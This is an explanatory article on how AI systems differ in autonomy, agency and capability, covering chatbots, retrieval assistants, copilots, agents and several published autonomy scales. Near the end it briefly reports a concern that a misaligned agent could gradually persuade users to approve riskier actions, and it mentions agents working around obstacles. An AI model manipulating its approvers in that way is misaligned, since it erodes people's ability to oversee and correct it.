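# Levels of Autonomy in AI Systems: Chatbots, Retrieval Assistants, Copilots and Agents

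## Chatbots, retrieval assistants, copilots and agents

AI products built on language models differ in how much they do without a person. A common classification has four kinds. A chatbot answers using only its language model and the conversation. A retrieval assistant fetches documents and then answers from them. A copilot sits inside the software a person is working in, such as a word processor or code editor, and suggests or drafts while the person decides. An agent pursues a goal by choosing and using tools over several steps. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a search engine or a mailbox.

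Writers tend to present chatbots, retrieval assistants, copilots and agents as successive generations. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a classification scheme for autonomous agents, describes a typical progression from text-only chatbots through retrieval systems to agents. "Generation" here refers only to the rough order in which the four kinds appeared. All four remain in use, and a single product can contain them all.

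An expense claim will serve as the running example. Suppose an employee paid €180 for a hotel room on a work trip and wants the money back.

### The language model underneath

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the two main stages of building such a model. In pre-training, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and it learns the patterns of language and many facts. In post-training, they adjust it for use, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer.

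An LLM "cannot act; it can only produce text," according to Weber's (2026) survey of 22 products and research prototypes, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. Any other ability comes from the software around the model, which is why models are distinguished from systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the distinction with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Chatbots, retrieval assistants, copilots and agents are all kinds of system, and the same model could in principle be used in any of them.

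### Chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) reports that it soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history. ChatGPT was new mostly in its dialogue format. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers from the model (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI used the rankings to train the model to give answers that people rated highly. At the launch, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that the problem was hard to fix, partly because this training had no source of truth to check answers against.

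A chatbot in the strict sense answers each message and then waits for the next. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), a survey of how researchers test agents, describes such systems as reactive and unable to sense or affect their surroundings.

Our employee can ask a chatbot how expense claims usually work and will probably get a decent answer: keep the receipt, fill in a form, and wait for a manager to approve it. But the company's travel policy was not in the training data, so if the employee asks for the nightly hotel limit, the chatbot may make up a plausible figure.

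Few leading products are still chatbots in this strict sense. ChatGPT now has web access, and Weber notes that in current chat products either the user or the model can call for a tool. These products still fit the definition whenever they answer without looking anything up.

### Retrieval assistants

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) deals with the missing travel policy by putting the relevant text in front of the model before it answers. The technique is older than ChatGPT. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined two components. A retriever searched a copy of Wikipedia, which the researchers had cut into 21 million passages of 100 words or so, by converting the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and finding the passages that matched best. A generator, which was an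 ordinary language model, then wrote the answer with the question and a retrieved passage as its input. In the simpler of two versions, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ runs over the $k$ best passages, five or ten of them during training. Each passage makes some answers more likely than others, and a passage that matches the question better counts for more.

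Retrieval made the output more accurate. People who compared 452 pairs of machine-written quiz questions judged the retrieval system more factual in 42.7% of cases and the same kind of generator without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. The researchers could also update the system's information by swapping the document index, without retraining. However, the generator can still answer from the model's memory. This helps when that memory is right, but it means an answer from a retrieval assistant need not come from the documents it fetched. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

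The form of RAG common today is simpler. Software splits an organisation's documents into chunks and stores a vector for each. It then finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's vector and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model plays no part in the search. In a newer variant, agentic RAG, the model chooses what to search for and can search again if the first results are poor, so it already acts as a small agent.

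An early commercial example is Business Chat, which Microsoft (2023) announced in March 2023 to answer questions from a user's own calendar, emails, documents and meetings. For the hotel bill, a retrieval assistant finds the travel policy and answers that the limit is €150 a night and that anything above it needs a written reason. It can show the relevant paragraph so the employee can check the answer, but it does not fill in the form.

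### Copilots

GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, opened a preview of GitHub Copilot on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). It worked inside the programmer's editor and used the code already there to suggest whole lines or functions as the programmer typed. Microsoft extended the idea to office work in March 2023, when it announced a copilot for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams and told users, "You decide what to keep, modify or discard."

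A copilot is also built into a host application, so it can read the open file and write into it using the application's functions. In the typical design Weber describes, one model call works out what the user wants and a second carries it out, for example by drafting a reply or building a chart. The user sees the result straight away and can keep it or ask for something else. GitHub treats this user review as a principle. According to Weber, GitHub points out in its FAQ that the product is called "copilot" and not "autopilot", and that developers should review the code before they run it.

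The employee opens the expense form, attaches a photo of the receipt and asks the copilot for a draft. The copilot enters the hotel, the date and the amount, picks a category, and writes a sentence explaining the extra €30. The employee corrects the category and presses "submit", and the finance department receives the form only then.

### Agents

An agent depends on tool use. Developers describe in the prompt what each tool is for and how to call it. When the model's output contains a call in the right format, the surrounding software executes it and usually feeds the result back to the model as text. The software also holds the passwords and permissions, so an agent can access only what someone has connected. The Model Context Protocol, a standard published by the AI company Anthropic, gives outside services a uniform way to describe what they offer.

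An agent works in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and repeating, so a single tool call does not make a system an agent. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out an influential version of this loop in *ReAct*. They gave a Google language model a Wikipedia tool with commands to search for a page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer. A handful of handwritten examples showed the model how to alternate between a "thought", an action and an observation. Formally, they enlarged the set of possible actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is language. A thought changes nothing in the world, but it becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next action, so a plan made at step one is still available at step five.

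The first results were mixed. On a fact-checking test the loop scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning step by step without tools. On questions that required combining several facts it did slightly worse, 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with the loop. In 47% of the loop's failures the reasoning went wrong in other ways, sometimes because the model kept repeating the same step, and in 23% the search returned nothing useful. Models have improved enormously since, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still in use. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop usually ends when the task is complete,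 and developers often add a cap on the number of rounds.

Adding memory and a trigger to the loop produces a system that can work for hours or days. Google Cloud's *Core concepts of AI agents* distinguishes working memory, which holds the current task or conversation; long-term memory, which keeps documents and facts about the user between sessions; and a permanent record of actions, which auditors can inspect. A trigger is an event or schedule that starts the work without a request from a person. In one of Google Cloud's examples, an alert about a disrupted shipment causes an agent to query other suppliers and compare the costs of switching and waiting. The agent then places a new order if a person approves.

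The agent starts when the hotel emails the employee a receipt. It reads the receipt, looks up the travel policy and finds that the room was €30 over the limit. It searches the mailbox for a reason, finds a conference booking that names this hotel, writes the explanation and files the claim. The employee learns of the claim from a notification. The agent looks for a conference booking because of what it has found so far, as nobody specified that step in advance.

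Enterprise platforms for building agents, including AWS's own Amazon Bedrock Agents, arrived in 2023 and 2024 and expanded considerably in the first half of 2025, according to the AWS guidance page *Timelines converge*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights Manus, a consumer agent that can search the web, develop software and make purchases online.

### The four kinds compared

| | Chatbot | Retrieval assistant | Copilot | Agent |
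|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | A person, with a message | A person, with a question | A person, while working in an application | A person who sets a goal, or a trigger |
| What the system can read | The conversation | The conversation and a set of documents | The open file and the data its host application supplies | Whatever its tools reach |
| What it can change | Nothing | Nothing | The file or form the person is working on | Whatever its tools have permission to change |
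| Who decides the next step | The person | The person | The person | The model, within limits that developers set |
| When a person sees the result | After each answer | After each answer, often with sources | After each suggestion | At checkpoints, or only at the end |
| The expense claim | Explains how claims usually work | Finds the company's rule | Drafts the form | Files the claim when the receipt arrives |
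| Well-known early product | ChatGPT (2022) | Business Chat (2023) | GitHub Copilot (2021) | Amazon Bedrock Agents (2023–2024) |

What a system can read and write expands step by step from left to right across the columns. The person controls the next step in every system except agents, where the model does. Weber's count of model calls per task shows the same break between copilots and agents. Chat and simple retrieval take one call and a copilot takes two, but coding agents have no fixed number because the model decides when to stop.

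The columns describe typical cases, and a product's label does not always show which one it fits. Weber found that vendors use "copilot" fairly consistently, and that their more recent move to "agent" coincides with a real change in design. Researchers use the labels less consistently. Two prototypes in the survey, one for managing farm data and one for choosing factory equipment, are called "copilots" although the user sees only the final result. One person classified all the systems, mostly from vendors' own descriptions, so even the finding about vendors is provisional.

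### Workflows and agents

Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents by who determines the steps. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent, the model directs the process as it goes. A workflow may call a language model at several points, say to write marketing copy and then to translate it, and it may branch, but only in ways a programmer specified. Workflows typically start from an event or a schedule and run with nobody watching, so running unattended does not make a system an agent. How long a system works alone (its autonomy) is separate from how much it may do (its agency).

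A workflow could also handle the hotel receipt by checking the mailbox, extracting the amount, assigning a category and creating the claim. On an ordinary receipt, the outcome would be the same as with an agent. But if the bill covers two guests, the workflow will flag an error or claim the full sum unless a programmer foresaw this case. An agent might find out who the second guest was, but it might also reach the wrong conclusion and act on it.

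Real products mix the two. Microsoft sells an Expense Agent for its Business Central accounting software, and its documentation lists a fixed sequence, from receipt intake and data extraction through categorisation to a monthly report, approval and posting. A shared mailbox can trigger this sequence. A model follows written instructions and reads the labels on the program's pages to determine each processing step. The employee must review every expense before submitting the report. The product therefore has an agent's trigger, a workflow's order of steps and a copilot's point of review. However, the documentation is unclear about the review, because it also lists "submission for approval" among the steps that the agent runs automatically. The settings may partly explain this, as Microsoft's *Introducing Expense Agent in Dynamics 365 Business Central* states that "autonomy is configurable".

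In a related version for Dynamics 365 Finance, an ordinary workflow triggers the agent. Microsoft describes one automated routine that scans a mail folder every hour and stores the attachments, and another that picks up the new receipts and calls the agent to extract their details.

The choice between these designs depends partly on cost and risk. Workflows are predictable. Agents suit problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance, but they cost more to run, and an early error can compound. Although Anthropic sells models that agents run on, it advises developers to pick the simplest design that works, and says that a single model call with retrieved documents is enough for many applications.

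### Why the older kinds remain

That advice partly explains why agents have not replaced chatbots, retrieval assistants and copilots. For example, an employee who only wants to know the hotel limit doesn't need a system that files claims.

The word "generation" also implies a neater chronology than the real one. GitHub Copilot appeared seventeen months before ChatGPT. The paper that introduced RAG is older than both, and Yao and colleagues published their agent loop in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Microsoft announced Business Chat and its office copilot on the same day. The usual order is therefore more useful for showing what each kind of system adds than for describing their history.

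Microsoft's current Copilot app shows how far the kinds now overlap. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *‘A new OS for work’*, that it combines chat, coding and the Office applications with Autopilot, an always-on agent that Microsoft bills by usage. GitHub had chosen to avoid the word "autopilot". The agent runs in the cloud and, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), keeps working after the user has switched off the laptop. For nested systems like this, Weber suggests classifying by the part the user deals with and noting separately what runs underneath. For the Copilot app, that means classifying each feature separately, because the product as a whole fits no single column of the table.

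## Autonomy, agency and capability

A product that spans several kinds of system, such as Microsoft's Copilot app, is better described by its properties than by a label. Autonomy is how far developers have designed a system to operate without human involvement. Agency is the range of actions the system is able and permitted to take. Capability is how well it performs tasks, whatever its permissions. People often confuse the three because they expect an advanced agent to be skilled, well equipped and independent.

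### Definitions

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". It treats autonomy as a design decision that developers make through constraints on the model and in the user interface, and one that need not lead to more autonomy when models improve. To illustrate this, the essay describes five versions of an imaginary agent with the same model, tools and environment, each given the same research request. They range from one whose user directs every step to one whose user can only watch or switch it off.

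Involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. The user can also be another AI agent that requested the work. By this definition, an agent that checks every step with the agent above it has low autonomy, even if no person is involved. For a product that people use directly, the definition amounts to operating without human involvement.

Feng and colleagues start from a common scholarly definition of agency, "the capacity to act intentionally". They interpret it broadly, so an agent has agency if it can form an intention for an action and carry the action out. Whether software can have intentions is disputed, but the dispute matters little here because, in their examples, an agent has more or less agency depending on its tools.

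In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) define agency in this practical sense, as what a system can perceive and affect, which depends on its tools and the data it can access. Their five levels of agency are working only from supplied text, using safe local tools, reading outside sources, making changes that are easy to undo, and making changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. An extra tool adds agency only if it lets the system achieve something new in the task at hand. They class an action's reversibility under agency and any requirement for human approval under autonomy. AWS makes a similar distinction.

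Feng and colleagues call an agent capable if it performs well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One benchmark they mention, OSWorld, contains 369 tasks in ordinary web and desktop applications. Morris and colleagues instead compare systems with people. On their scale, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. Neither measure depends on what anyone lets the system do outside the test.

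### Changing one property at a time

Autonomy, agency and capability can each change while the other two stay the same, as in the case of the agent that files hotel expenses. If developers require the employee to approve each claim before the agent files it, the agent's autonomy falls, but it keeps the same tools and model. If they disconnect the mailbox, its agency falls. It still runs on its own with the same model, but it can no longer find the conference booking that explains the extra €30. If they swap in a weaker model, its capability falls and it makes more mistakes, but it keeps the same permissions and still runs unsupervised.

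Disconnecting the mailbox also makes the agent worse at finishing claims. The separation therefore works only if testers hold the tools constant when they compare capability.

More extreme cases put the distinction under greater strain:

| System | Autonomy | Agency | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator agent that runs unsupervised all day | High | Low | Can be low |
| Agent with many tools that asks before every step | Low | High | Can be high or low |
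| Scheduled monitor that can only read | High | Low | Must be good enough to spot what matters |
| Very capable model used only for chat | Low | Low | High |

Feng and colleagues' calculator agent can call a calculator but cannot browse the web, and it processes large volumes of calculations in the background of an application. It shows that high autonomy requires neither broad powers nor much skill. One might object that it barely counts as an agent, since it has almost nothing to choose, but the example only requires a system that runs unattended.

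Feng and colleagues contrast it with an agent that has many tools and asks its user for feedback. Safin and Balta describe a stricter design, the "supertool", which updates database records or sends formal notices, but only when a human operator triggers each step. An agent that asks for feedback may decide for itself when to ask, in which case its autonomy stays low only as long as its judgement is good. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which stops the work at a fixed step whatever the output, from an escalation, in which the agent stops because it judges that it should not continue. Autonomy is therefore a design decision when the system uses checkpoints, but depends partly on the agent's capability when the system relies on escalation.

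Safin and Balta describe a monitor that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. Although it writes to the dashboard, it cannot alter any official record, so they consider it workable even under strict compliance rules. An accounting version might read all expense claims each night and list those over the limit. It could still cause harm, because staff who rely on the list will overlook whatever it leaves out.

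A very capable model in a chat window might explain an obscure tax rule better than most accountants, but it only responds to messages and cannot file anything. The same model could run the expense agent, so its benchmark scores don't predict how much a product built on it will do.

### Accounts with more dimensions

Three properties are still a simplification. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal provided by its operators or designers, without concrete instructions for how to reach it. Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if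 built to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

A person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and records the useful parts. A more agentic system can do these steps given only the topic.

Chan and colleagues use "agency" more broadly than Feng and colleagues do. In their framework, autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, so it is largely a component of agency. An agent that has many tools but asks before every step has high agency by Feng and colleagues' definition, but scores low on directness of impact. Chan and colleagues describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

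The hotel receipt example shows why it helps to separate underspecification from directness. A fixed workflow and an agent can both file the claim without human review, so a scale based only on human involvement puts them at the same level. But only the agent's task is underspecified, so the agent has to work out what to claim when a bill covers two guests.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, and ranges from A.0 (none) to A.5 (full). Goal complexity rises from a single goal that the system pursues directly (GC.1) to goals it generates itself (GC.5). Generality rises from one task, such as a single game (G.1), to all human cognitive tasks (G.5).

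Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. It combines how much the system can change (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact) with where it acts (in a simulation, in the real world through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world). Numbering each of these from 1 to 3 reproduces their table of levels:

$$E = \text{impact} + \text{environment} - 1$$

Constrained powers in the physical world (1 + 3 − 1) thus rank the same as intermediate powers that work through people (2 + 2 − 1). A system that can only observe gets zero in every environment.

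Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scheme to a program that plays the board game Go, a chatbot, a language model with tools and a self-driving car:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

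AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rank equally on autonomy, although AlphaGo could only play Go and Claude could operate a computer. The Waymo car ranks well above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, even though ChatGPT-3.5 handles far more kinds of task.

However, the four dimensions are not entirely separate from capability. Lassiter and Bent note that researchers measure autonomy by the agent's task performance, its role or the user's role, and they place Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale under task performance. At A.3, for instance, a system "can perform the majority of tasks independently", which a weak system could not do however much its developers allowed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a lower autonomy score partly because people need to verify its output, so its capability affects its score. Feng and colleagues try to avoid this. The efficacy scores raise a different problem. ChatGPT-3.5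 gets E.2 because its answers influence people, and by the same reasoning a read-only monitor whose briefings people act on should get more than zero.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) drew on all three accounts to decide which products to catalogue. A product had to operate with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and adapt to a variety of tasks. Thirty products met these and some further conditions on impact and availability. The calculator agent, the read-only monitor and the model used only for chat would not qualify. The index uses "autonomy" to mean technical automation without a human in the loop, which does not imply "independent volition".

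### The ISO/IEC definition

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines "autonomous" more strictly. An autonomous system is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" and can do so "without external intervention, control or oversight". A system subject to external intervention, control or oversight is heteronomous, and one that functions without human intervention under specified conditions is automated. The standard defines an "AI agent" as automated rather than autonomous.

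No product sold as "autonomous" appears to meet this definition. An expense agent that files claims unattended all year is automated in the ISO/IEC sense. To be autonomous, it would need to be able to adopt a different goal, such as renegotiating the company's hotel contracts, with nobody able to stop it. Running unattended, as Microsoft's Autopilot does, is not enough. Lassiter and Bent, citing earlier work, state that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. None of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile reaches GC.5, the level at which a system generates its own goals.

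The answer depends somewhat on what counts as a goal. The expense agent set itself the subgoal of finding a conference booking, and if subgoals counted, many agents would meet the first half of the definition. They would still fail the second half wherever someone oversees them or can shut them down. Even the most autonomous design that Feng and colleagues describe has an emergency off-switch.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers a different strict test, under which a system becomes autonomous when nobody retains authority over it, even if a person supplied its goal. The paper classifies a self-driving car as "delegated" if the owner sets the destination and can override the trip. ISO/IEC's wording also requires that the system can change the goal.

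The ISO/IEC definition also differs from those in other standards. The glossary entry *Autonomous systems*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, objects that several other definitions explicitly leave the choice of goal to someone else. The US standards agency NIST, for example, defines the autonomy of unmanned vehicles as their ability to achieve goals assigned by human operators or another system. In a draft vocabulary for the flight sector, the British standards body BSI (2024) defines autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control, which is close to Feng and colleagues' use of the term.

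Car engineers tend to avoid the word "autonomous". One told Mobility Engineering, an industry publication, that the standard for driving automation advises against it and that it can suggest self-governance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their levels of autonomy from that standard.

### Does autonomy simply follow capability?

People delegate more to systems that work well, which suggests that capability and autonomy are separable only in theory. Few companies would let an agent file claims unchecked if it got one in five wrong. Once it gets nearly all of them right, checking each one seems a waste of time. Lassiter and Bent report that Morris and colleagues link their levels of autonomy to their levels of capability, and Feng and colleagues concede that capability "can clearly influence autonomy".

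The method Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy strengthens the objection. In an "assisted evaluation", testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help from a user. If it reaches a chosen success rate, $T$, they assign it the highest level. Otherwise they repeat the test with more and more user involvement until the agent reaches $T$, and the involvement it needed determines its level.

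Suppose an expense agent handles 85% of claims correctly on its own. It gets the top level if the threshold $T$ is 80% and a lower level if $T$ is 90%, with the same design in both cases. A better model could also raise its level without a redesign. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to how much involvement its developers designed in.

Capability influences autonomy but does not determine it. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, and they can let a less capable one run alone on simple, well-defined tasks, as with the calculator agent. They may have good reasons to limit a capable agent's autonomy, such as keeping a person accountable for a decision or letting users practise a skill.

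Safin and Balta take a middle position. They treat autonomy and agency as separate dimensions but argue that developers cannot combine them freely. The more autonomy a system has, the fewer chances people have to correct its errors, so a highly autonomous system can be reliable only if developers limit it to what the model can handle alone. A company that wants an agent to make payments would accept more human checks, and one that wants no checks would restrict the agent to reading or to changes that are easy to undo. Safin and Balta present this as a qualitative sketch, without measurements. Their argument implies that capability limits how much autonomy is prudent, but someone still has to decide how much to grant.

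Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates based on a similar idea. An outside body would certify the maximum level of autonomy for an agent with a particular model, set of tools and environment, and developers would have to renew the certificate if they changed any of these.

The distinction holds up better for the autonomy that developers build in than for the autonomy that people allow in use. An employee who approves every claim without reading it gives a closely supervised agent nearly as much freedom as an unsupervised one. Feng and colleagues make a related argument about safety tests that measure whether an agent can earn money by itself. They argue that an agent that fails alone but succeeds after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

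## Levels defined by the human's role

Engineers graded human involvement in automated systems on numbered scales decades before language models existed. The best-known early scales cover underwater robots and cars, and newer ones apply the idea to AI. Each scale measures something slightly different, so level 3 on one does not correspond to level 3 on another.

### From underwater robots to cars

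In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked on the seabed by itself. Sheridan and Verplank therefore studied underwater vehicles that a person controls remotely with a computer's help in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978).

Their scale has ten levels and describes a single decision. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and just one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 the computer acts first. At level 7 it always reports what it did afterwards, and at level 8 it reports only if the person asks. At level 9, as VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* words it, the computer "informs the human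 only if it, the computer, decides to". At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

The scale is based on who chooses, who acts and what the person learns about the action. With the hotel claim, a level 3 system would offer the employee a few possible expense categories. A level 5 system would file the claim after the employee approved it with one click, and a level 6 system would file it at the end of the day unless the employee objected. Level 5 has a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts without asking while a person watches and can intervene. Levels 6 and 7 roughly fit that description, but at level 9 the person may never learn that the system acted.

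A single number cannot show that a system does most of the looking-up but none of the deciding. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set a different level for each stage, so a system has four numbers. An expense copilot might read the receipt and compare it with the travel policy unaided, suggest a category for the employee to confirm, and leave the submission to the employee.

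The car industry went back to a single scale with SAE J3016, its standard for driving automation, which has six levels. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) summarises them. At level 0 the driver controls everything. At level 1 the car handles one function, such as steering or accelerating, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the car takes over the safety-critical functions in certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take them back. At level 4 it drives itself in certain areas and weather, and at level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

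These levels depend on how much of the driving the car does, who acts as the backup and where the arrangement applies. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where it applies, since a passenger has nothing to do in either car. Level 3 is awkward because the car does all the driving yet depends on a person who may have stopped paying attention. When the car reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over, and in the standard's basic model it disengages a suitable time later, assuming the driver has responded. The problem is milder for a software agent that stops to request help, because it can usually wait until someone answers.

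SAE offers its levels as a shared vocabulary, not a specification, but even as a vocabulary they don't work well for everyone. *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* notes that consumers are often confused about what their cars can do, and proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". The person behind the wheel mainly needs to know who is responsible for watching the road, though engineers may need all six levels.

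### Google DeepMind's six levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to AI in general in *Levels of AGI* (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Besides the capability scale described earlier, they proposed six levels of autonomy, named after the AI's role, and gave example risks for each.

| Level | What the AI does | Example risks |
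|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Nothing; the person does all the work | Those that exist already |
| 1. Tool | Automates routine subtasks under the person's full control | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant | Plays a substantial part, but only when a person calls on it | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Works as an equal and coordinates goals and tasks with the person | People treating the AI as human, for example by forming one-sided relationships; rapid social change |
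| 4. Expert | Leads the work while the person gives guidance or does subtasks | Widespread ennui; mass job losses; a decline in the belief that humans are special |
| 5. Agent | Works fully autonomously | Misalignment, where the AI's goals differ from what people intended; concentration of power |

The risks broadly grow from personal harms to threats to society as a whole. They are illustrative, and a risk at one level remains at the next. For example, people can over-trust an agent at least as much as a consultant. The risks also depend on factors other than autonomy. A recommendation system that radicalises its users does so partly because it reaches millions of people.

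In this scheme, progress in capability "unlocks" the higher levels, although designers may still choose a lower one. Feng and colleagues object to this emphasis, arguing that powerful models make effective agents at every level, not only at the top.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues borrow the idea of roles but assign them to the user, so two of the names appear in the opposite order. At Morris and colleagues' level 2, the AI is a "consultant" that waits until someone calls on it, while at Feng and colleagues' level 3, the user is the "consultant" and advises an agent that runs the work.

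| The user's role | Who plans | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Directs the whole workflow; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan and the agent's work, reassigns tasks and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comments, requests changes and pauses the work |
| 4. Approver | The agent | Decides in advance which actions need approval, and responds when the agent is stuck |
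| 5. Observer | The agent | Switches the agent off |

All five versions of the imaginary agent work on a computer shared with the user. Each can browse the web, operate other programs, run code and write documents. The user wants to know how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT appeared.

**Operator.** The user breaks the question into parts and decides to start with published reports. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report at the click of a button and looks up literature on any concept the user highlights. When the user opens a code editor to chart some data, it offers to complete the code. Feng and colleagues place products that use the "copilot" metaphor at this level, which they recommend for high-stakes expert work and for people who are still learning a skill. The agent must notice when a choice is a matter of judgement,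 such as which data source to trust, and leave it to the user.

**Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, and the user adds, deletes or changes steps directly. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. They work at the same time and put their findings in a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent keeps repeating the same search or makes up references, the user can take over and finish that part. Because the agent works independently, it may be busy with its own tasks when the user wants it.

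**Consultant.** The agent plans the whole project, from a broad literature review to the data analysis, and shows the plan to the user. The user would rather see the research questions before any data work, so the agent removes the data analysis and revises the plan. During the work, it asks which areas of the literature deserve more attention and checks its references with the user. The user can comment on the growing document, pause the agent or have it redo a step.

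The difference between taking over the work and sending comments about it matters when something goes wrong. A collaborator who finds a wrong figure in the report can correct it, while a consultant has to describe the error to the agent, which may misunderstand the comment or change three other paragraphs as well. Feng and colleagues say only that a consultant "may" have no way to take control, so the boundary between the two roles is not strict. It is also unclear how to classify a product that locks the document while the agent is writing and lets the user edit it afterwards, since that user is a consultant during the work but can rewrite everything at the end.

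This boundary depends more on the interface than on the model. Removing an edit button can move a product from level 2 to level 3 even if the agent works as before. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design decision, but it also means a product at a higher level may not have a more sophisticated agent.

**Approver.** Before the work starts, the user can list actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan for information only. It identifies the sources that require a login, asks for the passwords and skips any articles it still cannot open. It decides by itself which datasets to download and analyse. When it later needs a key for an analysis tool and the user has none, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Before compiling the report, it asks the user to confirm the format, an informal document with bullet points.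 If the user says no, it offers other formats.

The agent asks both a consultant and an approver about the report's format. It asks the consultant what the report should achieve, but asks the approver to accept a format it has already chosen. The agent consults the user to gather knowledge or preferences that shape the work. It seeks approval only to clear a blocker, which can be a failure it can't get past, missing credentials or a consequential action that needs the user's permission.

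The weakness of this level is that the agent must judge which actions are consequential. In the example, it asks about bullet points but not about the dataset, although the choice of data could determine the report's conclusions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that agents may struggle to recognise which actions matter. They also worry that users will approve requests without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade such users to accept riskier actions. They recommend this level for work with many low-stakes decisions. Even for such work, an agent that stores passwords is a more attractive target for attackers.

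**Observer.** The agent produces the entire report from the original request. It revises its plan as it reads, collects data from government agencies and earlier economics papers, writes the code for the charts and edits the text in several rounds. If it meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it. The user can only read the activity log or stop all activity with an emergency switch.

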